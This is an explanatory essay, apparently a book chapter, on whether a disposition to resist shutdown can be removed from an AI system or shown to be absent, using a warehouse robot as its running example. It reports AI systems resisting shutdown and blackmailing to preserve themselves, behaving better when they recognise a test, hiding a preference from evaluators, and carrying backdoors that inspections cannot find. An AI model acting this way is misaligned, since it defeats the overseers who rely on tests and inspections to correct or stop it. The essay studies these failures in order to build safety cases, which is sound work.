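Before the edit, the average point was (3, 5) when a shutdown was due and (1, 5) otherwise. Afterwards it is (2, 5) in both cases. Belrose and colleagues prove that once the averages are equal, no linear reader can predict the label better than a constant guess. A linear reader's average output over a group of points equals its output at the group's average point, so its average output is the same for groups with the same average point. A constant guess equal to that shared output does at least as well as the reader, because for squared error, or any other convex measure of error, the error of an average output is never greater than the average of the errors. The paper also proves the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear reader does better than a constant guess.

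Convexity matters here because some uses of a linear score do not depend on a convex measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when its average is the same in two groups of cases. Suppose the score is 0, 0, 0 and 4 in four cases where a shutdown is due, and 1 in each of four cases where none is due. Both groups average 1, but in a random pair with one case from each group, the shutdown case has the lower score three times out of four. A later stage that only checked whether the score was below 0.5 would classify seven of the eight cases correctly.

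Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But when they retrained this classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap widened to 15.8 points. This can happen because LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men across all the biographies, but those averages can still differ within a single profession.

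### Erasing a concept from every layer

If researchers erase a concept from only one layer, a later layer may be able to reconstruct it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which edits every layer in order, computing each new edit from the representations that the earlier edits produced. They used it to remove part-of-speech concepts, such as "noun" and "verb", from models with between 160 million and 30 billion parameters.

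Scrubbing made the models much worse at predicting text. The measure was the average number of bits of information a model needed to predict each byte, so lower is better. Scrubbing raised this from 0.62 to 1.96 in the largest model, Meta's LLaMA 30B. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting from word frequencies alone. Removing random directions instead made almost no difference to either model, so the damage came from losing the concept. If the warehouse robot's network used "which machines are running" as widely as language models use parts of speech, scrubbing it could leave the robot unable to do its job.

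Choosing which layer to erase from is also difficult. Linear probes identify parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information from a single layer reduced performance most at layer 11, near the end. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a network uses a concept where they can read it most easily.

### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

Suppose electricians switch off the robots in odd-numbered bays on odd dates and those in even-numbered bays on even dates. One number inside a robot's network is 1 on odd dates and 0 on even dates. Another is 1 if the robot is in an odd-numbered bay and 0 if it is in an even-numbered one. A shutdown is due at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not at (0, 1) or (1, 0).

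Both groups have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). Neither number correlates with shutdown, so LEACE subtracts nothing and all four points stay where they are. Yet the two numbers together determine exactly when a shutdown is due. Subtract 0.5 from each and multiply the results:

| Point | Centred coordinates | Product | Shutdown due |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | Yes |
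| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | No |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 | No |

A linear reader cannot multiply two of its inputs together, but an ordinary neural network layer can. Concept scrubbing gives some protection, because if a layer outputs the product as a separate number, the average of that number differs between the two groups and the next edit removes it. But no edit follows the last layer, so that layer could compute the product and immediately use it to choose an action.

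Belrose and colleagues recognise this limit. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation is feasible only with detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the network could store the information in something like an encrypted message. They also suggest that a network trained under constant erasure might learn to encode the concept only nonlinearly. Some other erasure methods aim to make the representation completely statistically independent of the concept, and if they succeeded, no reader could recover it.

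### Compensation after removal

Researchers can also disable a whole component instead of erasing a concept, but other parts of the network may then compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced for unrelated statements. In one example, when they disabled an attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), another attention layer two layers later contributed much more to the right answer than before. Other late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the score the answer had lost.

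Disabling a layer that contributes 10 points to the right answer's score therefore lowers that score by only about 3. Researchers who judged the layer's importance by this drop would underestimate it, and designers who disabled the layer to remove an ability would leave most of that ability in the network.

This compensation happened immediately, without retraining. An earlier study had found similar backup components in a small model, GPT-2, and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model's developers did not use it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. They leave open whether the later layers rebuild the missing information or only restore its effect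 on the answer. Later studies of self-repair include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

The 70 percent figure is for recalling facts, and resistance to shutdown might behave quite differently. But a disposition can have more than one causal basis, and this experiment shows that a network can switch to a second basis within a single computation.

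### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning changes the weights of a trained network to remove knowledge from it. An unlearned model may fail every question about a topic and still recover the knowledge after brief retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that even ordinary training on unrelated text quickly undid the effects of a leading method for suppressing knowledge.

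One explanation from earlier research is that training a finished model usually adds a thin "wrapper" around its abilities and rarely changes them. Further training can remove the wrapper. The knowledge was therefore masked, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass.

The speed of relearning helps distinguish masking from removal. If a network has lost some knowledge, it should need about as much training to recover it as a similar network that never had it. If it recovers much faster, part of the knowledge was probably still there.

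### Steering Gemma away from blackmail

Gemma's representation of self-preservation remained even though its rate of blackmail fell by 46 points, with little loss of general knowledge. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* identifies a direction in Gemma's activity that aligned with statements affirming self-preservation. Removing the refusal direction raised the share of answers affirming self-preservation from 11.4 to 61.4 percent, and suppressing a direction linked to the model's identity as an assistant had a similar effect by a separate mechanism. The paper concludes that the koan direction, which is distinct from the self-preservation direction, reduced blackmail through a pathway that involves neither self-preservation nor refusal.

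The steering therefore reduced blackmail steeply without removing the representation that a designer would most naturally have targeted. This result does not support the idea that removing a concept is the way to reduce it. The steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs Gemma without the added direction gets the original behaviour.

Changes in behaviour are also weak evidence about motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, as it chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper counts KEEP as avoiding shutdown, but states that choosing it does not show a goal or motive of self-preservation. So a model that switches from KEEP to STOP has not necessarily lost such a motive, since it may never have had one.

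### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the data

A network cannot recall a fact that it has never encountered and cannot work out. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small language model to select which of those to discard. This filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version discarded every flagged document, or 8 to 10 percent of the total.

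On the public multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers so dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities.

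The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the excluded subject. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone equipped to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect collecting good text on the subject to be harder.

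The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by training models on documents containing false biology. The training did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

Filtering has a more basic weakness, because it cannot prevent a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a network's processing of harmful text, reduced this problem. But every defence they tried failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

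A network can also learn an excluded skill from permitted data. In a small experiment, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) examined a network trained to compress and rebuild images of only five of the ten handwritten digits. Its compressed versions of the other five also kept enough detail to rebuild them with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. A fact about a particular virus is harder to piece together from other facts than a 3 is from other digits, which may be why filtering worked so well for biology.

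### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Filtering also needs accurate labels. A filter for biology will miss a paragraph about infection in an article on medieval trade. Gradient routing lets developers train a model on all the data and remove a topic afterwards.

In ordinary training, a procedure calculates how to change every weight to reduce the network's error on each example. These calculated changes are called gradients. Gradient routing blocks some of them, so that examples about the chosen topic change only, or mainly, a reserved group of weights. After training, the developers delete these weights.

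The method can work even if some relevant examples are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have become useful for the topic, the network also uses them on unlabelled examples about it. This reduces its errors on those examples, so the other weights have less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in several layers. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

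One experiment tested gradient routing and filtering on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, because filtering left all the unlabelled ones in the data. When every story was labelled correctly, filtering held up best against retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it routed.

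Deleting part of a model can affect more than the intended topic, as a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters shows. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words to a reserved part of the model, then deleted that part. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology documents. The remaining increase in error was 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for ordinary text. The removal was therefore selective in the end, but retraining on two documents is a mild test of whether it lasts.

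Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In their version, labelled examples of the unwanted topic change only the reserved weights. For some of the other examples, they switch the reserved weights off during training so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They then retrained it, along with models made by other methods, until each predicted biology articles as well as a model with nothing removed.

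| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to reserved weights and deleting them | 350 |

The last method comes close to real removal as measured by relearning speed, because the model relearned biology no faster than models that had never read the biology articles. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

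Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge escapes from the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights to remove the Spanish, the model still knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as the model grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

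The method would work better on larger models if the trend continued, but even the largest of these models is tiny compared with commercial systems. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not what somebody could do with their help. They also expect their models to have the same weakness as models trained on filtered data when somebody supplies the missing information.

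### Concept bottlenecks

Designers can also force a network's reasoning through concepts they have chosen and named. In a concept bottleneck model, a first stage turns the input into scores for the named concepts, and a second stage makes its decision from those scores alone. If "shutdown" is not among the named concepts, the second stage seems to have no way to take it into account.

But a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose one concept for the warehouse robot is "aisle blocked", with a score between 0 and 1. The first stage gives 0.85 when a box blocks the aisle and 0.95 when an electrician does. A person checking the scores would judge both correct, since the aisle is blocked in both cases. The second stage can still tell the cases apart by checking whether the score is above 0.9. If an electrician in the aisle often means that the robot will soon be off, this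 distinction helps predict how many pallets the robot will move. Training the two stages together then rewards the first stage for leaking this information. Training the first stage alone removes that incentive, but it may still happen to give higher scores for people than for boxes, and the second stage can learn to use the difference.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this route but discards real uncertainty, and other routes remain. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, many of which describe no real situation, such as an aisle that is both empty and blocked by a pallet. A network could use one of these combinations to encode something that isn't on the list. Training it to get the concepts right discourages this, but a code that appears only rarely adds little to the overall error. As with the lending model, removing a concept from the list does not remove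 the information if other variables can carry it.

### From knowledge to dispositions

Nearly all these successes at early exclusion concern knowledge. Filtering worked for biology, but other researchers had less success with toxic and generally harmful text. Models trained without such text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They doubt that it works for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. They formed this hypothesis to explain existing results, and nobody has tested it on resistance to shutdown.

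If it is right, filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing resistance to shutdown. A robot that wants to keep moving pallets doesn't need rare knowledge to see how a locked door could help. Even if its designers removed every mention of off switches from its training data, it could learn about them from the label on the electrical panel, much as the filtered biology models used a passage they were given. The reason to resist would come from the robot's goal and surroundings, and filtering removes neither. The experiments with stories about well-behaved AI showed that text has some influence on dispositions, but they worked by adding text rather than filtering it out.

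*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that are almost the reverse of filtering. One includes an instruction in the training prompts to bring out an unwanted trait, and the other adds a direction for the trait to the network's internal activity. Both protect the model from acquiring the trait. The first resembles the case in which models learned to write insecure code without becoming malicious because the user had asked for insecure code. Deliberately including the unwanted element during training may thus work better than leaving it out for preventing a disposition.

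One experiment did remove something like a disposition. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares, two of which were targets called Diamond and Ghost. They wanted it to go to Diamond, but they could check which target it reached in only some of the trials, and the agent could see which targets they could check. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid Ghost when they could check and to head for a nearby Ghost when they could not. The researchers then built an agent with a separate module for each target, and used each trial they could check to train only the module for the target the agent had reached. When they switched off the Ghost module, the agent went to Diamond even when they could not check. With checks on 5 percent of the targets, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks.

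This method removed unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that appeared only when nobody was watching. It worked because the agent visited Ghost often during training, the researchers could recognise the visits they observed, and the remaining module could steer the agent sensibly by itself. To do the same for the warehouse robot, designers would have to let it obstruct some shutdowns during training, recognise enough of those obstructions, and rely on absorption to capture forms of resistance that it had not yet tried.

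## Whether the absence of a disposition can be verified

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot believe it has no disposition to resist shutdown. The robot stops whenever somebody presses the button, and the company's insurer wants a signed statement that the disposition is absent. The designers could support the statement with a mathematical proof, test results, or an inspection of the robot's network.

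### Rice's theorem

No single procedure can settle the question for every possible robot. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program does, such as never resisting shutdown, rather than properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

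To see why, suppose a checker could read any robot's code and always determine correctly whether the robot will ever resist being stopped. An engineer could then write a robot program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code whenever somebody presses the stop button. If the checker answers "never resists", the robot resists. If it answers "sometimes resists", the robot always stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

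The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, an engineer can verify in an afternoon that a robot's stop button physically cuts the power to the motors and that no code can override it. A checker can also return "cannot tell" when a program is too complicated, just as a strict compiler rejects some harmless programs. The theorem does not apply to the form of a goal, which is why an induction proof was possible for the warehouse's goal grammar.

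Melo, Máximo and colleagues conclude in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that guarantees should come from a system's architecture and not from checks on a finished system. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Their main example is halting, which means always finishing. Additions, multiplications and the simple functions between a network's layers each take a limited time, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

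If the network's input also has a fixed length of L bits, anyone could in principle verify its behaviour by running it on all 2^L inputs. A greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 80,000 bits, so the check would take 2^80,000 runs. Melo and colleagues admit this is intractable. They mention a quicker method that examines whole regions of inputs in which the network behaves linearly, and suggest designing systems with at most about 2^80 possible states.

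### From provable programs to learned ones

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true for the fixed-length inputs they use, but not when inputs can be any length. For example, a program could accept a whole number n, run another program for n steps, and resist shutdown only if the other program has finished by then. The first program always halts, but finding out whether it ever resists shutdown requires finding out whether the other program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that.

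The more serious difficulty is that harmlessness, unlike halting, does not carry over from parts to wholes. Additions and multiplications have no disposition to resist shutdown, but a network made almost entirely of them may well have one. To extend the method to resistance, somebody would have to find components that never resist shutdown and ways of combining them that preserve this property. Nobody has done this for networks that learn from data, because their behaviour depends on the numbers that training puts into the components.

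Melo and colleagues propose a filter instead. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute. The filtered system then provably satisfies the judge function, whatever the network has learned. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining this function. For the warehouse robot, it would have to detect resistance from a single command, although "drive to the electrical room" may be part of a delivery or an attempt to obstruct. The filter also needs an acceptable substitute for every situation, and "stand still" would not be safe if the robot were already parked against the door.

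Agents complicate this further because they call a network repeatedly and feed its outputs back in. Each call halts, but the loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, or an accumulating penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. A counter outside the planner's control would guarantee that the robot's program ends after, say, eight hours, but it would not prevent the robot from locking a door in the seventh hour. The penalty is weaker because it affects only a system that maximises the stated utility, and whether a trained network does so is part of what the insurer wants to know.

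The paper reports no experiments, and it concedes that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned. Its case for building provable parts is sound. For the robot, those parts are the brake, the timer and the filter, but the proof does not cover the learned planner.

### Behaviour that a dishonest trainer has hidden

So far we have assumed that the designers are honest. The insurer may also worry that a contractor who trained the network deliberately hid a mechanism in it, known as a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the bank approves it.

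"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers, both assuming an inspector with limited computing power. In the first, the inspector can only query the classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no inspector without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. In the second, the inspector has the full weights and the training data. For two simple kinds of network that begin with a layer of random weights, no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. This result assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard.

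The second theorem does not cover modern language models, and neither theorem implies that honest training produces hidden behaviour by accident. Both theorems do limit certification, though. An inspector who rejected every backdoored network of these two kinds would also have to reject nearly all the honestly trained ones, because no feasible inspection can tell them apart.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a weaker attacker cannot hide a backdoor as well. This attacker's secret rule for triggering the behaviour affects training only through the labels on some of the examples. Training therefore learns the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can repeat the process to recover it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret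 was a single position in the input, and the attacker could not install a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

This is of limited help to the insurer because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the behaviour, and someone asking whether any hidden behaviour exists has none. Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger as separate problems.

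### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose the robot resists shutdown with some unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it never resists in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so testers rule out every p for which a clean record had less than a 5 percent chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

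Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the robot resists in none of 3,000 trials, the designers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it resists in at most 0.1 percent of shutdowns like those tested. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million trials without resistance, and no number of trials would lower it to zero.

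An unreviewed forum report from late 2025 shows how much the limit depends on n. Fortin-Dominguez and Fortin-Dominguez gave three commercial models a text of nearly 10,000 characters that ranks truth above self-preservation, then tested them in Anthropic's blackmail scenario and related ones. They report no harmful act of self-preservation in 4,312 trials, which would give a limit of 0.07 percent, or about 700 cases in a million uses. The forum automatically rejected the report under its rule against work that relies heavily on language models.

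The report's trial counts for the three models are 1,440, 1,440 and 432, which add up to 3,312. Many of these trials were repeats, because for two of the models the researchers ran 72 versions of the scenarios 20 times each. If a model responds in much the same way each time it sees the same version, 20 runs provide little more information than one.

| What counts as an independent trial | n | Upper limit on the rate |
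|---|---|---|
| Every trial in the stated total | 4,312 | 0.07% |
| Every trial in the three models' figures | 3,312 | 0.09% |
| Each version of the scenarios, for one model | 72 | about 4% |

The zero also depends on what counts as a failure. An automated classifier flagged 158 responses as harmful. In 95, the model confronted an executive about an affair, and in 63 it disclosed information. The researchers reread all 158 and concluded that the models had acted on principle, not to save themselves. They relied on the models' stated reasons, but the added text included instructions to reason in exactly this way. An insurer would care more about the disclosures than about the motives behind them. If all 158 responses count as failures, the rate is 4.8 percent.

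Even a perfect count would apply only to situations like those in the test. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios were artificial and that nobody designed any of them to defeat the added text. The warehouse designers could avoid artificial situations by counting the robots' ordinary shutdowns. Twenty robots that stop every night provide 7,300 trials a year, and a year without failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.04 percent. But that limit would apply only to overnight stops and wouldn't cover the day the manager scraps the robots.

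### Models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use, but a system that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Suppose the robot recognises 90 percent of its tests and always complies in those. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit on its behaviour in use. The designers usually don't know what share of tests it recognises, so they can't correct for this.

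Language models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the blackmail experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation. The difference may exaggerate the effect of suspecting a test, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded. A model already inclined to refuse might also be more inclined to remark that the scenario looks staged.

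More realistic tests and tests drawn from records of real work would help. But to see how the robot responds to being permanently replaced, a tester has to stage the replacement, perhaps hundreds of times, and a capable robot may notice that the replacement never happens.

### What a probe can miss

Inspecting the network could avoid this problem, since a system that behaves well in a test may still have unusual internal activity. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from that activity whether a certain concept is present. If a probe can predict from the robot's activity that a shutdown is due, the activity contains that information, though the robot may not be using it.

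A probe that finds nothing shows only that this type of probe, at the layers examined and on the inputs tried, could not extract the concept. As with linear erasure, a linear probe misses any concept that the network stores only in nonlinear combinations of numbers. Kaneko, writing about backdoors, argues that a linear probe is a weak choice for a defender with full access, who could train a model as expressive as the network itself. But a powerful probe can give a false positive, because it may infer from the maintenance calendar in the robot's input that a shutdown is due even if the robot never does.

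To train a probe to recognise resistance, researchers also need labelled examples of the robot resisting, and a robot that has always complied provides none. They can train a second robot to resist and build the probe from that, but the first robot might represent resistance differently.

A disposition may also have no internal sign until something triggers it. While the robot is moving pallets and nobody is near the electrical panel, it may have no representation of resisting shutdown for a probe to detect. If its resistance would come from a general planner working out how to finish the deliveries, the robot would form the plan to block the door only when the electrician arrived. Researchers would have to look for the plan at that moment, so they would again need to stage a convincing shutdown.

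A complete list of everything the network represents would be better evidence than a few probes, but someone would have to show that it was complete. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods are unlikely to provide highly reliable assurance about deception. He still considers them worth having as one layer of defence among several. Melo and colleagues would instead put the effort into architectures with built-in guarantees, so that less depends on interpreting a network after training. However, no known architecture guarantees what a learned planner will do.

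### Absent or suppressed

Mao calls the hardest case "suppressed teleological frustration", where "teleological" means goal-directed. A system in this condition prefers to continue existing, but training has taught it not to express that preference. Mao presents this as a theoretical risk and does not claim that any current system has it.

A suppressed preference is more dangerous in a more capable system. A weak system can do little about it, but a stronger one could exaggerate how indispensable it is, make other systems depend on it so that replacing it becomes expensive, or choose what to emphasise when it reports to its evaluators. It could do all of this without openly resisting. For example, the warehouse robot might store its map of the building in a format that no other robot can read.

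Mao admits that outputs cannot separate such a system from an indifferent one. That can be true of any particular set of tests, but not under all conditions. A preference that never affected behaviour, even after retraining or a large gain in ability, would not be dangerous. So the two systems differ in their dispositions, and testers have to find the conditions under which the difference appears.

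### What the text scores measure

Mao built a tool that scores a text on four features: references to the writer's own future, self-protective language, attachment to goals, and directness. One version counts phrases, and the other measures how close a text is to two sets of reference texts, one in which the writer accepts an ending and one in which the writer looks forward to continuing.

Mao asked six models to describe themselves, 100 times each. By phrase count, none of the 300 texts from three Claude models expressed attachment to goals, compared with 36 of 100 from GPT-4o and 83 of 100 from Mistral 7B. But when the texts were scored by closeness to the reference texts, where a higher score means more attachment, Claude averaged 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.80. Mao suggests that the second measure detects any talk of purpose. He also remarks that suppression would produce this pattern, in which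 the content is present but the telltale phrases are missing. A house style that avoids phrases like "I must continue" would produce the same pattern.

In another study, he asked Claude Opus 4.7 to imagine its situation in a year, and in many of its answers a newer model had replaced it. He then told it that it would cease to exist in a year, with no successor. Its average score for references to its own future fell from 0.33 to 0.08, and 52 of the 100 texts scored zero. He thinks real indifference would produce this pattern, but grants that the model may have learned it from what Anthropic has published about retiring models. A simpler explanation is that the second prompt left less future to write about, so a person who badly wanted to live might also score low.

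His training experiment has a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 8B moved closer to the accepting reference texts after training on 500 synthetic ones, but GPT-4o had written 300 of those in response to the same prompt that produced some of the reference texts, so successful training would raise the score almost automatically. As a control, Mao trained another copy on 500 texts in which an AI says it wants to persist and grow. This copy's score for attachment to goals should have risen, but it fell from 0.95 to 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the copy trained on acceptance. Its phrase count did rise, from zero to 0.11, and its scores for future references and directness moved slightly in the expected direction.

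The data can therefore show that models write about themselves in different styles and that a little training changes the style, but not whether a preference is absent or suppressed.

Mao proposes three other checks. The scores should stay stable when somebody tries to provoke self-preserving language. Probes of the reward model, the separate network that scores outputs during training, should find no value placed on the system's continued operation. And a system that has the means to prevent its shutdown should not use them. A system that has learned to hide the disposition could pass the first check. The second examines the wrong network, because a trained model can learn aims that its reward model never contained. The third is the most informative, but it has all the limits of testing. Mao concedes that the distinction may be impossible to test in practice, and places it in the design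 specification instead. The specification describes what designers should aim for, but an insurer cannot use it to tell whether they achieved it.

### Comparing answers across roles

A test may detect a suppressed preference more easily if no single answer reveals it. In the two-role test of Migliarini and colleagues, most of the models tested favoured whichever system they were playing. Each answer can look like ordinary business advice, and the bias appears only when somebody compares the answers from the two roles. The test includes no questions about how a model feels about replacement, and training a model to write calmly about its own end does not directly train it to give consistent advice about software upgrades.

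The test can also separate bias from random error. When a model reverses itself, it favours either the system it is playing both times or the other system both times. If the model's role makes no difference to its answers, random errors produce the two kinds of reversal equally often. Suppose a robot's planner is tested on 1,000 cases. If it reverses itself in its own favour in 60 and against itself in 55, it is probably just inconsistent. If the counts are 60 and 2, its role is affecting its judgement. Migliarini and colleagues report that reversals against the model's own side were extremely rare.

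A clean result would not prove that the disposition is absent. A model that recommended the old system in both roles would count as consistent, even if it did so because it was biased against replacement in general. A model that recognised the test could recommend the upgrade every time. The model also plays the system facing replacement for only one conversation, so the test may show how it predicts an employee would behave more than what it would do if its own developer retired it.

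Interventions on the network provide a different kind of evidence. For example, removing Gemma's refusal direction made it affirm self-preservation far more often. Designers could also measure how quickly a compliant robot learns to resist from a few examples, as researchers do to check whether a model has unlearned knowledge. If the robot learned no faster than a comparison robot, that would be good evidence of removal, but only for the kind of resistance in the examples. The designers would also have to know that the comparison robot lacked the disposition.

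### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long had to write them. The format suits the warehouse designers because it makes them say which claim each piece of evidence supports.

The designers could defend the claim that, in this building and with this version of the software, the robot rarely attempts to resist shutdown and any attempt would fail. They could not defend the broader claim that it has no disposition to resist under any conditions. Test results support the claim that attempts are rare, provided the designers describe how they chose the situations, how many were independent, and what they did to keep the robot from recognising them as tests. The claim that an attempt would fail can be proved, because it concerns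 the brake and the wiring, not the learned planner.

The failure rates of the two safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose tests show that the robot resists at most 1 in 1,000 shutdowns, and the emergency breaker fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Multiplying the two gives at most 1 failure in 10 million shutdowns. But if the robot resists by parking in front of the breaker, nobody can reach it when it is needed, and the true limit is close to 1 in 1,000. The designers can repair the argument by putting the breaker in a room that the robot cannot enter or block. This protects the workers whether the robot's preference for survival is absent, suppressed or visible.

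If a contractor trained the network, the case also needs evidence about the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed procedure correctly, and could supply the random numbers, since the second kind of backdoor they describe depends on tampering with them. Producing the proof would take the contractor considerably more computing than the training. It would also help only a customer who already knows which procedure to ask for, not one who is paying for the contractor's expertise.

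The case should include results from probes and two-role tests as supporting evidence. A positive result would be a reason to keep the robot out of the warehouse, while a negative one justifies only a little more confidence. The case should also state what would invalidate it, such as retraining, new tools or a rewired building. If an update lets the robot plan a week ahead instead of an hour, the count of clean trials restarts at zero, because the earlier 3,000 tested the robot without that ability.
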